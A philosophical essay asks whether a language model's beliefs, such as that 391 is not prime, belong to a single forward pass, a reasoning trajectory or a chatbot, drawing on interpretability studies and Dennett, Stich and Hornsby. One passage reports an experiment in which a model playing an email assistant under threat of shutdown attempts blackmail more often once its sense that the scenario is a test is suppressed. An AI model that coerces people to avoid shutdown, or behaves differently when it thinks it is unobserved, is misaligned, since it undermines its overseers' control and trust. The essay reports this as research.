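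Kim and colleagues also tested whether the conversational style affects performance. In a smaller model, they found an activation pattern associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" and strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 number puzzles. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and the traces contained more questions, disagreements and changes of perspective. Strengthening randomly chosen patterns helped much less.

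In another experiment, a model was rewarded only for correct answers and formatting, and its reasoning came to contain more questions to itself and more disagreement with itself. A model first trained on dialogues learned faster than one first trained on monologues about the same problems, reaching about 38 per cent accuracy after 40 training steps, compared with 28 per cent.

These experiments are good evidence that the conversational style helps with reasoning. They don't show that the voices are separate believers, and Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the traces are discussions in a simulated group or one mind simulating a discussion.

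The compression test can be used to compare these readings. Treating a trace as several voices means describing each voice and marking where it speaks, so the predictions have to improve enough to justify the longer description. They might if one voice kept returning, for its own reasons, to the view that 391 was prime, while another kept rejecting it. In the invented trace, no voice defends the first impression once the division succeeds. Treating the trace as one system that changes its mind predicts this with a shorter description. The better reading could therefore differ from trace to trace.

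### Conversational characters as real patterns

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, apply Dennett's test to the characters people talk to when they use a chatbot. They argue that these characters plausibly do have beliefs and desires if interpretationism is right. They argue against Jonathan Birch, who regards the lasting conversation partner as an illusion. He points out that in a conversation of ten exchanges, ten copies of a model in ten data centres might each process one. Keeling and Street reply that the character is a pattern in the conversation, not something inside any of these copies, so different copies can sustain it, much as several men in turn play the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*.

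Keeling and Street don't think every useful ascription identifies a mind. In their main test case, Roberta and Callum play Dungeons and Dragons as the Ruthless Queen and Cadenza the Bard. Callum can predict the Queen's next move from her desire for order at court. He can predict it equally well from Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her beliefs about the Queen. The second explanation needs two minds instead of four, and it also covers what happens when the players step out of character. Keeling and Street therefore deny that the Queen has a mind of her own.

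They then argue that chatbots are different because their characters have no comparable player. One possible player is the language model, but several copies or versions may contribute to a single conversation, and they cite evidence that trained models show no unified psychology outside dialogues. Another is the user, who might be projecting a mind onto the chatbot, as the castaway Chuck does with Wilson, a volleyball, in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck and his brother separately predicted what Wilson would do from its supposed beliefs, they would have no reason to agree. But two users can check their predictions about a chatbot against its replies and correct them in the same way.

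The volleyball comparison works well, but the argument against treating the model as the player is weaker. Different copies of a model share the same weights and can therefore share dispositions, and a psychology might belong to a system even if the system needs a conversation to display it. Keeling and Street's own standard also counts against some characters. The bad mathematician that a chatbot plays on request would be like the Ruthless Queen, because the usual assistant character can explain the mathematician's mistakes too. Keeling and Street accept a similar limit for a chatbot told only "You are a pirate", because the instruction and the training to predict text may explain its behaviour well enough.

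If their argument works, the character believes that 391 is not prime, and it can keep this belief across many trajectories. Their account is harder to apply to a long reasoning trace. They hold that characters arise when a user and a model, or two models, interpret each other, but the user contributes nothing while the model is writing its trace. They could answer that the trace is part of how the character prepares its reply. Either way, their argument supports attributing the belief to something larger than the trajectory.

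### Whether patterns are too easy to find

McAllister objects that Dennett's test cannot separate real patterns from spurious ones. We can divide any string of numbers into a pattern and noise in infinitely many ways, by subtracting any pattern of the same length and treating what is left as noise. He considers the proposed criteria for excluding some of these patterns insufficient and concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are. If he is right, an interpreter could find almost any belief in a reasoning trace by treating enough of the text as noise.

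Counting the bits needed to describe the noise partly answers this. If we subtract an arbitrary pattern from the data, the remainder usually takes as many bits to describe as the original data, so the pattern doesn't shorten the description. Rescuing a bad interpretation makes the description longer with each excuse. Dennett imagines someone insisting that Ella didn't believe her gun was loaded, because she took the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and then explaining that mistake by some further fantasy. According to the blog Geometry Matters, Millhouse has proposed a stricter test, on which a pattern is less real the more complex the interpretation it requires.

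Even so, too many patterns pass the compression test, because the same regularity can appear under many descriptions. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, discuss a further requirement from James Ladyman and Don Ross, which counts a pattern as real only if ignoring it would lose information about the data. They propose to make this exact with Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity $K(S)$ of a string $S$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and $K(S\mid T)$ is the length of the shortest program that does so when it can use $T$ as an input. The difference,

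$$I(S:T)=K(S)-K(S\mid T),$$

is the amount of information that $T$ carries about $S$.

We can use this idea to ask what an ascription at one grain adds to an ascription at another. Let $S$ be the text of a conversation and $T$ the statement that the system in it believes 391 is not prime once the division has appeared. Adding that the last trajectory believes the same thing is redundant, because it wouldn't shorten the description of $S$ any further. But $T$ leaves out how the model found the divisor. Adding that the first trajectory wanted to find one, and knew that 7 and 13 had failed, could shorten the description of the trace. On this stricter test, we could keep some beliefs and goals at the grain of the trajectory alongside those at the grain of the conversation, but we couldn't repeat every belief at every grain.

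### Whether a useful ascription makes a believer

Dennett uses astrology to answer another objection, that an ascription can help an interpreter without being true. Astrologers claim to find patterns in events, but he observes that people have got rich only by selling those patterns, never by betting on them. Like the outcome of a bet, the model's answers about tiles and teams would confirm or refute a prediction regardless of what we hoped to find.

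He also holds that beliefs, as patterns, would have effects. A "Free Lunch" sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and we can predict this better from what the sign means to passers-by than from the colour of its letters. He thinks a difference in meaning is a cause when it makes a testable difference to what happens.

Fodor thinks a reliable pattern of this kind must come from a clearer pattern inside the head. Dennett illustrates the alternative with a second set of dot frames, which begin as blurred clusters. A program repeatedly picks a small group of dots and gives them all the majority colour, until fairly sharp edges appear. The result resembles the noisy squares, although there were no clean squares at the start. He suggests that putting thoughts into language has a similar effect, because separate words make the thoughts look more definite than the processes behind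 them. The sentence "So 391 is not prime" might also be more definite than anything in the activations that produced it.

This makes Dennett's position coherent, and he claims only that it is quite possibly right. It doesn't refute Fodor, because a sharp pattern in behaviour could come from either kind of process. Compression also can't rule out Blockhead, a machine that only looks up its replies. A representationalist can therefore accept every figure in the 391 example and still deny that the model believes anything, unless some state inside the network carries the content.

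## Whether the activations of a single pass can carry the content of a belief

A representationalist would want to find the content that 391 is not prime in some internal state. The activations of the pass that runs after "So 391 is" are an obvious place to look, and evidence from them could support four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The activations carry the information that 391 is not prime. To show this, a probe has to tell composite numbers from primes by the activations alone, including numbers that were not in its training set.
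2. The activations represent 391 as not prime, so they could also be wrong about a number. This requires an account of what the state is for, and cases in which it gets a number wrong.
3. The network uses the representation. If researchers edit it to represent 391 as prime, the output has to change to match.
4. The representation is a belief that 391 is not prime. The network has to treat the content as true, as opposed to imagining it or attributing it to someone, and combine it with goals and other contents as a believer would.

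Researchers can edit activations without a theory of what the activations are for, so they often have evidence that a model uses a state before they have shown that the state can be wrong. Millière and Buckner warn that without such a theory, a state that carries information and affects the output might be a mere link in a causal chain.

### Othello-GPT

The classic experiment uses Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip each other's discs. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3 D3 C4 F4 E3". Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the lists included no rules and no description of the board, and that the game has far too many positions to memorize. Even so, the model learned to give legal moves high probability.

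To find out how, the researchers trained probes. They ran lists of moves through the model, recorded its activations, and paired these with the actual state of each square. For a yes-or-no feature, the simplest probe computes

$$\hat y=\sigma(w\cdot x+b),$$

where $x$ is the vector of activations, $w$ is a vector of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $\hat y$ is close to 1 when the feature is present and close to 0 when it is absent. Other probes are small neural networks. The Othello probes had to classify every square as black, white or blank, and their error rate was 1.7 per cent.

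This result supports only the claim about information, since the probes might have computed the board from a record of the moves. The researchers therefore edited the activations so that the probes gave a different colour for a square. With the simple probe above, for instance, adding a multiple of $w$ to $x$ pushes the reading towards "yes". When the rest of the pass ran, the model's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, which would be hard to explain if the activations only recorded the moves.

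The altered square and the changed prediction occur in the same pass, so a single pass can contain a state that carries content and that the network uses. That state also has a plausible standard of correctness, since training rewarded the model for predicting moves that were legal on the actual board.

Millière and Buckner report later research suggesting that Othello-GPT relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict and whose results it combines. Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence shows a patchwork of rules alongside a model of the board. The finding counts against crediting Othello-GPT with one coherent view of the game, but it doesn't undermine the experiments on single squares, because editing a square still changed the predicted moves in the right way. Millière and Buckner add that there is no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out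 future moves to find a winning line. It seems to use its representation of the board only to predict the next move, which is much less than we expect of a belief.

### Looking for truth itself

Researchers have looked for a general sign of truth in a model's activations by training probes on statements known to be true or false, because a probe for one square of a board can't show what the model takes to be true about cities or numbers.

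Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested popular probes of this kind in 2024. According to Millière and Buckner, probes trained on a set of statements did worse than chance on the negations of those same statements. This is more revealing than a score at chance would have been. Suppose a probe really detects whether a city and a country go together:

| Sentence | Correct answer | Probe's answer |
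|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | True |
| Paris is in Japan | False | False |
| Paris is not in France | False | True |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | False |

A probe that ignores "not" and gets 95 per cent of the plain sentences right will get only 5 per cent of the negated ones right. A score below chance therefore suggests that the probe has found something that usually accompanies truth in plain sentences. The model may still represent truth in some other way that the probe missed. If a model can correctly judge both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", its activations must distinguish the two sentences somehow.

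Millière and Buckner still relied on this result in their 2026 survey. They also report that Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for belief representations and concluded that current methods fail them. On that evidence, we cannot yet trust any probe to read a model's opinions on arbitrary subjects.

### Why a token's probability is not a degree of belief

According to Millière and Buckner's summary, Keeling and Street argued in 2025 against treating the probabilities at the end of the pass as the model's degrees of belief, which would be simpler because it ignores the activations. Their argument also applies to two other ways of measuring a model's confidence.

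One could ask the model how confident it is, but the answer is more generated text, and chance affects which tokens the sampler picks. One could instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. The counts then depend on settings that the user controls, such as the temperature $T$, by which the sampler divides the network's raw scores before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

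Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$. If "not" and "prime" are the only candidates and "not" scores one point higher, the model writes "not" 73 per cent of the time at $T=1$ and 88 per cent at $T=0.5$. The activations that produce the scores are the same at both temperatures, so it would be odd if the model's confidence differed.

Reading the probabilities directly avoids the noise of repeated trials but runs into the "bridging problem" between tokens and propositions. After "So 391 is", the model could begin to express the conclusion that 391 is not prime with "not", "composite" or "divisible", so we would have to add their probabilities. But "not" might also begin "not even", which is true of 391 but leaves open whether it is prime. To decide how much of the probability of "not" counts towards the proposition, we would need to know how the sentence would continue, but the pass gives probabilities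 only for the next token.

This is a good objection to reading beliefs off the output, but it leaves open whether the activations encode degrees of belief. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Shai and colleagues (2024) with sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between unobserved states and produce symbols with probabilities that depend on the state. After seeing symbols $x_1,\dots,x_t$, an ideal observer would assign each hidden state $s$ the probability $P(s\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$. Networks trained to predict the symbols learned to represent these probabilities geometrically in their activations, even when the possible combinations of probabilities formed a fractal. The activations also held information about later symbols that wasn't needed to predict the next one.

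Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the activations in effect represent the network's degrees of belief about the hidden state. The experiment shows that a pass can carry graded content distinct from its output probabilities, but it depends on an artificial process for which researchers can calculate the right probabilities. There is no such benchmark for 391, since an ideal observer would be certain that it is not prime.

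### Representing what someone else believes

Models also represent the beliefs of characters in stories. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave the language model Mistral-7B short stories in two versions. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees this happen in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each version with a statement about what was in the pitcher, and trained probes to classify the statement as true or false, both from Noor's point of view and from that of an all-knowing observer.

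Probes on many of the model's attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer, could recover the observer's answer. Most probes for Noor's answer did no better than guessing, but those on some heads in the middle layers were over 80 per cent accurate. The researchers then pushed the activations towards the pattern for "true for the character, false in fact". With this push, the model answered the questions about both versions correctly for 58 per cent of stories, up from 31 per cent without it, while a random push gave 32 per cent. Its accuracy on the version where the character sees the change fell from 95 to 85 per cent.

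Zhu and colleagues go too far when they interpret the observer's point of view as the model's own belief. The observer's answer is whatever is true in the story, and a reader can follow a story without believing that Noor or her pitcher exists. In this example, the observer's answer is also the last milk to go into the pitcher, so a probe could find it without detecting anything like acceptance.

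Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the process in more detail, mainly in the model Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters each fill an opaque container with a drink, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. The activations for each drink's token include markers for the character and container that go with it. The activations at the end of the question contain matching markers. Attention uses the match to retrieve the position of the correct drink, first or second, and then uses that position to retrieve the drink itself.

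To test this, they copied activations from the end of another story's prompt to the end of the original prompt. In the original story, the correct answer was coffee, the second drink. In the other story, the characters came in the opposite order, the drinks were different, and the correct answer was tea, the first drink. Copying activations from after layer 56 changed the answer to tea in all 80 cases. Copying them from layers 34 to 52 consistently changed it to beer, the first drink in the original story, which was not the correct answer to either question. At those layers, the activations must have carried something like "the first drink", and not yet the word "tea".

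These experiments show that activations can bind a person, an object and a property together, which is necessary to represent a content such as "Carla thinks the cup holds coffee". A model can use that content without believing that the cup holds coffee, just as a detective can work out that a suspect thinks the safe is empty while knowing that it is full. If the model believes anything here, it believes something about Carla, and perhaps only about what is true of her in the story.

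### Asking another model what the activations contain

A probe answers only the question researchers trained it to answer. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers ordinary questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?", and others required the oracle to predict the text before or after the activations.

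They tested the oracles on 20 versions of a model that developers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracles identified the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. On another test, which involved hidden instructions in coded text, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. The secret words didn't appear in the prompts, so the activations must have carried information that came from the weights.

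Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that oracles partly answer the worry that a probe may find information the model doesn't use, because oracles don't depend on labelled examples. But Karvonen and colleagues did train theirs partly on labelled examples, and an oracle is a powerful model that can infer much of the answer itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. An oracle that recovered "17 × 23 = 391" could correctly answer that 391 is not prime even if the original model had never drawn that conclusion. The secret words largely avoid this problem, but an oracle can name the word without the state it reads being what produces the model's hints. An oracle's answers are therefore evidence that the activations contain information, and researchers still have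 to edit the activations to find out whether the model uses it.

### Content that a model can report and reuse

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) begins by noting that some circuits in the human brain adjust our posture without our noticing, whereas we can describe an image that comes to mind and use it in deliberate reasoning. In the study itself, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar difference in Anthropic's Claude models. They take no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

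Their main tool is the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how a small change to the activations $h_{\ell,t}$ at position $t$ affects the final-layer vectors at that position and later ones. They averaged this over positions and 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Multiplying an activation vector by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into vocabulary scores gives a ranked list of words that the activations tend to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many texts picks out contents that the model could put into words in a suitable context. A few of these word vectors together never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations.

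Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They divided their representation of each concept into a part that the word vectors could reproduce and a remainder, which contained about 93 per cent of the variance. Swapping the first part for that of another concept brought the new answer into the model's top five in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in only 5 per cent. A probe can therefore detect a lot of information about a concept in activations that contribute little to what the model reports.

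They also tested whether the model uses the same content for different purposes. They swapped the vector for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answers for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, these swaps produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 with a stronger edit. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other part of its activations, or the lens may not capture how it represents them. Either way, we can't assume that a similar edit would change what the model writes about 391.

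Content that the model can report and use in many ways is closer to belief than Othello-GPT's representation of the board, because people can normally use what they believe in whatever they are doing. But it may still be only an idea the model is entertaining. When the researchers told a model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first on the lens's list across a range of layers, but that would not count as believing anything about an orange.

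The activations also show some evidence of acceptance and rejection. When the researchers began a model's reply with a factual error, such as the wrong capital city, words like "false" and "despite" often appeared in the lens, and the model nearly always corrected itself or stopped. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive who was planning to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the prompt. When the researchers removed the vectors for such words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. We would expect roughly this change in an agent that stopped believing a situation was staged, but the researchers removed the vectors at every token, so they intervened in many passes rather than just one.

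A belief also needs a complete content. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lens gives a list of words without showing how the concepts fit together. The list "391, prime, not" would fit both "391 is not prime" and "391 is prime, not even". Prakash and colleagues did find concepts bound together, but in stories the model had no reason to accept as true. No single experiment discussed here has shown a complete proposition that the model both accepts and can put to many uses.

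### The case for and against belief content in one pass

The best argument for belief content in the pass after "So 391 is" has five premises:

1. Its activations distinguish 391 from a prime number. This is very likely if the model has just written "17 × 23 = 391", and a probe could confirm it.
2. Training gave the state that makes this distinction the function of tracking whether numbers are prime. This is plausible for a model trained on arithmetic with checkable answers, and less so for one trained only to predict text.
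3. The state raises the probability of "not", and would also guide answers to questions about divisors or rectangles of tiles. The swaps with countries show that one state can have many uses, but the poor results for numbers leave this premise uncertain.
4. The model accepts that 391 is not prime, and isn't merely supposing it or writing it for a character. This is the least secure premise, because the evidence about words such as "false" and "fake" is indirect.
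5. A state with this content and this role is the vehicle of a belief. Representationalists should agree, but interpretationists will say that the state is at most a cause of the behaviour that makes the ascription correct.

If all five premises hold, the pass carries the content of a belief, although its bearer may be something larger.

Opponents can argue that beliefs guide behaviour as a whole, while states in a pass seem to guide only parts of it. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. If the edit had changed a belief about the language, the continuation should have changed too. This is a serious objection to calling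 the edited state the whole of a belief. However, people can also act on information that they don't use in what they say. Someone who knows that the bakery has moved may still walk to the old shop out of habit, and we don't conclude that they had no belief about its location.

Another objection is that a belief has to remain available for later reasoning, while the activations of a pass disappear when it ends. The usual reply is that much of their content survives in the keys and values that later passes read from the cache, or from a rebuilt copy of it. In the stories about drinks, the activations at the end of the question retrieved what the model had stored at the drink's token. Gurnee and colleagues also planted a concept in the activations for a user's message, and the model could report it in its reply. When they disabled the 1 per cent of attention heads that best relayed such content,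 the rate of correct reports fell from 54 to 9 per cent.

The reply rebuts the claim that nothing in a pass lasts long enough to be used, but the cache makes keys and values from a given layer available only to the same layer in later passes. Content that first appears near the end of one pass can therefore affect only the last few layers of the next. Writing the content down removes this restriction because the tokens of "So 391 is not prime" enter every later pass at the first layer. This may be why removing the most active word vectors harmed Sonnet 4.5's performance on math problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

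## Whether a forward pass stands to a trajectory as a brain event stands to a person

If a pass contains a state that only later passes can fully use, the pass resembles an event in a human brain. A burst of activity in someone's visual cortex may help her believe that it is raining, but we wouldn't say that the burst believes it. Someone who attributes beliefs to trajectories could argue that passes lack beliefs for the same reason. This argument relies on distinguishing what a person thinks and does from what goes on inside her, a distinction that philosophers have understood in two ways.

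### Pain, persons and brains

Dennett introduced the distinction between personal and sub-personal levels of explanation in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), using pain as his example. If a woman burns her hand and pulls it away, we can say at the personal level that she is in pain, that she knows where it hurts, and that this is why she moved. Dennett claims, in a passage quoted in Hornsby's *Personal and Sub-Personal* (2000), that we can say nothing more in the vocabulary we use for persons. To explain more, we have to turn to the sub-personal level, that of her brain and nervous system, and there we are no longer talking about her pain.

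Hornsby and John McDowell think the personal and subpersonal levels differ in the kind of explanation given at each. A personal explanation gives reasons. For example, you got on a bus because you thought it went to Westminster, and you would have taken another if you had thought differently. A subpersonal explanation describes mechanisms, and no description of your neurons would show that getting on that bus was sensible. Hornsby accepts that subpersonal explanations are about parts of persons, but denies that the difference between whole and part captures the distinction. We also explain the behaviour of a mass of gas, which has a pressure and a temperature, differently from that of its molecules, even though neither the gas nor the molecules do anything for a reason.

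In *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, Drayson reads Dennett as distinguishing explanations of a whole person from explanations of the person's parts. In the 1960s, psychologists had begun to break down abilities such as seeing depth into simpler ones, and to assign each to a subsystem that "discriminates" or "evaluates" something. Dennett wanted to show that this was legitimate psychology. On this reading, both kinds of explanation use psychological vocabulary, but one applies it to the person and the other to the person's parts. Drayson also notes that pain, Dennett's own example, isn't an attitude that gives reasons in the way beliefs and desires do.

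The two readings differ on whether size matters when we compare a language model's passes with its trajectories. Suppose we ask why the model wrote "not" after "So 391 is". We could give a reason, that 17 × 23 = 391, or a mechanism, that certain attention heads retrieved certain values. Both explain the same word, so Hornsby's distinction doesn't separate passes from trajectories by size. Drayson's reading does make size relevant, since a pass is part of a trajectory. But a whole can have properties that its parts lack without being a thinker, as the gas example shows.

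### The argument and its first premise

The argument by analogy is short:

1. Beliefs belong to persons and not to the events in their brains.
2. A pass stands to a trajectory as a brain event stands to a person.
3. So passes don't have beliefs, though trajectories may.

The first premise is about the bearer of a belief, so it allows a brain event to be the vehicle. Drayson points out that Fodor and William Lycan take a person's beliefs to correspond to states of her subsystems. Davidson thought that explanations by reasons follow their own rules, but he still held that each mental state is identical to some physical state. On any of these views, activations in a single pass could be the vehicle of a belief held by something larger than the pass.

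One reason to accept the first premise is that a brain event is something that happens, whereas a believer is something that exists for a while and changes its mind. But this also counts against the trajectory, which is something that happens too. A person's hour of thinking about 391 doesn't believe anything either. To exclude passes without excluding trajectories, we need a different reason why brain events don't have beliefs. The obvious one is that they occur in only part of a person.

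### Whether parts can think

In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, the neuroscientist Bennett and the philosopher Hacker (2006) argue that it is a mistake to ascribe thoughts to parts of a thinker, much as it would be a mistake to say that an aeroplane's engines fly. They call this the mereological fallacy, after the theory of parts and wholes. In their view, it makes no sense to say that a brain believes something, because nothing would count as a brain behaving like a believer. A little girl who sees the cat run under the sofa can toddle over, look for it and seem puzzled if it isn't there, but her prefrontal cortex can't do any of these things.

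Dennett replied that parts of our brains do things that are "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing, jumping to conclusions", and that this justifies stretching the ordinary words to cover them (quoted in Drayson 2024, *Personal/Subpersonal Distinction*). Drayson gives the example of Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's model of working memory, which uses three components to explain how people do mental arithmetic or follow directions. One component rehearses speech-like sounds, another handles visual and spatial information, and a third coordinates the other two. Dennett argued that explaining an intelligent person by intelligent parts doesn't just postpone the problem, because each part is less intelligent than the whole it helps to explain, until we reach parts so simple that we no longer need psychological words for them.

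He also suggested that a part of the brain can "sort of" believe something, as a young child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor. Bennett and Hacker answer that the child can say "Daddy is a doctor" and point to his office, which a part of a brain cannot do. They mock the idea by adding that brains are "sort of" oceans too, since there are brain waves, but this doesn't explain away the success of models such as Baddeley and Hitch's. *The Nonsense View*, a chapter about the dispute, argues that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by its own standards, and notes that neuroscientists who know of it don't endorse it. Their usage is relevant because the criticism is supposed to rest on how words are properly used.

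Still, the parts in the model of working memory mostly just have to store, rehearse and coordinate. The part that rehearses sounds doesn't have to believe anything about them for the model to work. Cognitive science therefore gives us good reason to ascribe information and simple abilities to parts of a thinker, but much less reason to ascribe beliefs to them. This is enough to support the first premise.

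Bennett and Hacker would probably not support attributing beliefs to trajectories, because they also think it is a mistake to ascribe thoughts to computers. They argue that calculating requires a grasp of many concepts and rules, which computers cannot have. On their view, a computer produces the result of a calculation without anything literally calculating, just as a slide rule does. Ascribing thoughts to a computer is not a mereological mistake, since a computer isn't part of a thinker. They would presumably deny that the pass, the trajectory or the model believes that 391 is not prime.

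### How a pass differs from a brain event

The second premise has more serious problems. A neuron responds to signals from other cells and sends out its own, whereas a forward pass draws on the whole text so far. If a user asks for a one-word answer to whether 391 is prime, a single pass and the sampling step may be enough to provide it, but neither a neuron nor the prefrontal cortex can answer a question on its own.

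Passes also don't fit Dennett's account of how parts explain a whole. The parts he had in mind are simpler than the whole and do different jobs, but every pass runs the same network, whether it leads to "17" or "prime". Attention heads and layers are better candidates for a language model's subpersonal parts, because each does only part of the computation in a pass.

If forty clerks each read a file, added one word to it and went home, any of them might believe that 391 is not prime, though none would have written a whole sentence saying so. So something can have beliefs even if it contributes only one word. But a clerk could also answer further questions about the file on her way home, and she would change her mind if someone showed her a mistake in it. A forward pass has no such dispositions of its own. This is an objection to attributing beliefs to a pass, but it doesn't depend on any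 comparison to brains.

The analogy is also circular. In the human case, we know who the person is before we learn anything about her brain, because she has a body and a history and we can talk to her. Hornsby notes that we can mark out the personal level only by referring to whole beings of a certain kind. For a reasoning model, the dispute is about which thing, if any, is the whole being, and the second premise simply gives the trajectory that role. Someone who thought the conversation was the believer could just as easily compare the trajectory to a brain event, while someone who favoured the pass could compare the pass to a person and its attention heads to parts of the brain.

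To avoid this circularity, defenders of the analogy need an independent way to identify the "person" in a reasoning model. Drayson explains that some philosophers reserve the word for rational, reflective agents who can be responsible for what they do. On that view, infants and machines have no personal level. Most cognitive scientists use "person" more loosely for any individual or cognitive system, so they need a way to tell which capacities belong to the individual and which to its parts. On one proposal, a capacity belongs to the individual if it is suitably integrated into the individual's behaviour. For example, we can say that someone believes oranges are not green if she never picks an orange when asked for green fruit, even if she has never thought about it.

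Integration into behaviour is a useful criterion because it doesn't assume an answer about trajectories, but it does require something that behaves. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that a bare language model does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system such as a chatbot. He considers it misleading to speak of the beliefs of "a completely passive entity". This supports attributing beliefs to something larger than a single forward pass. But the chatbot exists before the trajectory starts and can produce others afterwards, so by this criterion the believer seems to be the chatbot, with the trajectory as an episode in its history.

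Some recent empirical work also describes a believer that changes as it reasons. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer underlying beliefs from models' outputs and test how well these beliefs predict other outputs. They find that highly capable models "are usefully described as holding beliefs", and propose ways to study how beliefs evolve within one instance of a model as it reasons. If this description is right, the instance has the beliefs, and they change over the course of the trajectory.

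### States that carry information but aren't beliefs

Even if the analogy fails, it is useful to compare the states inside a forward pass with those in a brain. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) uses the term "subdoxastic" for psychological states that help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs.

For example, fluent speakers can judge that a new sentence is grammatical without being able to explain how they know. Stored information about grammar presumably guides their judgement. Béla Julesz showed people two copies of a random pattern of dots, one to each eye. When the copies were identical, people saw no depth. When he shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section appeared in front of or behind the rest. The visual system must have registered the shift, but people could report only the depth. In another experiment, E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs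 of a girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but couldn't say why.

Stich proposes two features that distinguish beliefs from such states. The first is access. If a cooperative adult believes something and is asked about it, she will generally say so, and she will usually be conscious of the belief when she turns her attention to it. The second is inferential integration. Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief can lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs.

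Suppose a woman's language system stores a rule of grammar, and she believes that if this rule holds, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She won't conclude that he is mistaken, because she can't use the stored rule as a premise. A linguist who explicitly believed that the rule holds would probably draw that conclusion.

Drayson warns against treating "subdoxastic" and "subpersonal" as the same. Stich thinks beliefs are themselves states of a subsystem, one whose states are accessible and integrated with each other. On his view, a state is subdoxastic because it is isolated, not because it is in a part of the person. Drayson finds the two confused in an argument by José Bermúdez, who says that Fodor's theory is about subpersonal states, that subpersonal states are cut off from conscious evaluation, and that the theory therefore can't account for such evaluation. She replies that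 he uses "subpersonal" in two senses. It would be a similar mistake to argue that a state must be cut off from a model's reasoning because it occurs within a single pass.

### Testing the state that encodes "17 × 23 = 391"

We can apply Stich's tests to the pass that runs just after the model has written "17 × 23 = 391". Suppose that pass's activations encode the equation. If the user then asks whether 17 × 23 is 391, the model will probably output "yes". This doesn't establish access to the earlier state, because the answer comes from later passes, which could read the equation in the text or work out the product again.

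Stich uses Hess's photographs to discuss a similar problem. If we ask a man whether the pupils in one of them are larger, he may look and notice that they are. Stich thinks it is more natural to say that our question led him to form a new belief than that it drew his attention to one he already had. By contrast, a woman who is asked for her mother's maiden name already knows it.

To find out which case the model resembles, researchers could leave the written equation unchanged, edit the activations to encode a different product, and see whether the model's later answers change. The written equation would presumably still have some influence, but a change would show that the model's report depends partly on the earlier state. Gurnee and colleagues planted a concept in a model's activations and the model reported it, which shows that later passes can access content that isn't in the text.

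We could adapt the Chomsky example to test for integration. Suppose the prompt says that if 17 divides 391, the answer key in a textbook is wrong. A capable model that has written the equation should conclude that the key is wrong. It should also be able to work out that 391 chairs fit into 17 equal rows. If editing the state that encodes the equation changed both answers, the state would be well integrated.

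Other states in the same pass might be much more isolated. To multiply 17 by 23, a network could register that 7 × 3 ends in 1 and use this only to get the last digit of the product. If that state had no other effects, it would resemble the information about the shifted dots. Such isolated states might also help explain why Gurnee and colleagues' swaps worked poorly for number words.

So a single pass might contain both a state with the role of a belief and a subdoxastic state. They would differ in what they contribute to other answers and inferences, most of which would occur in later passes.

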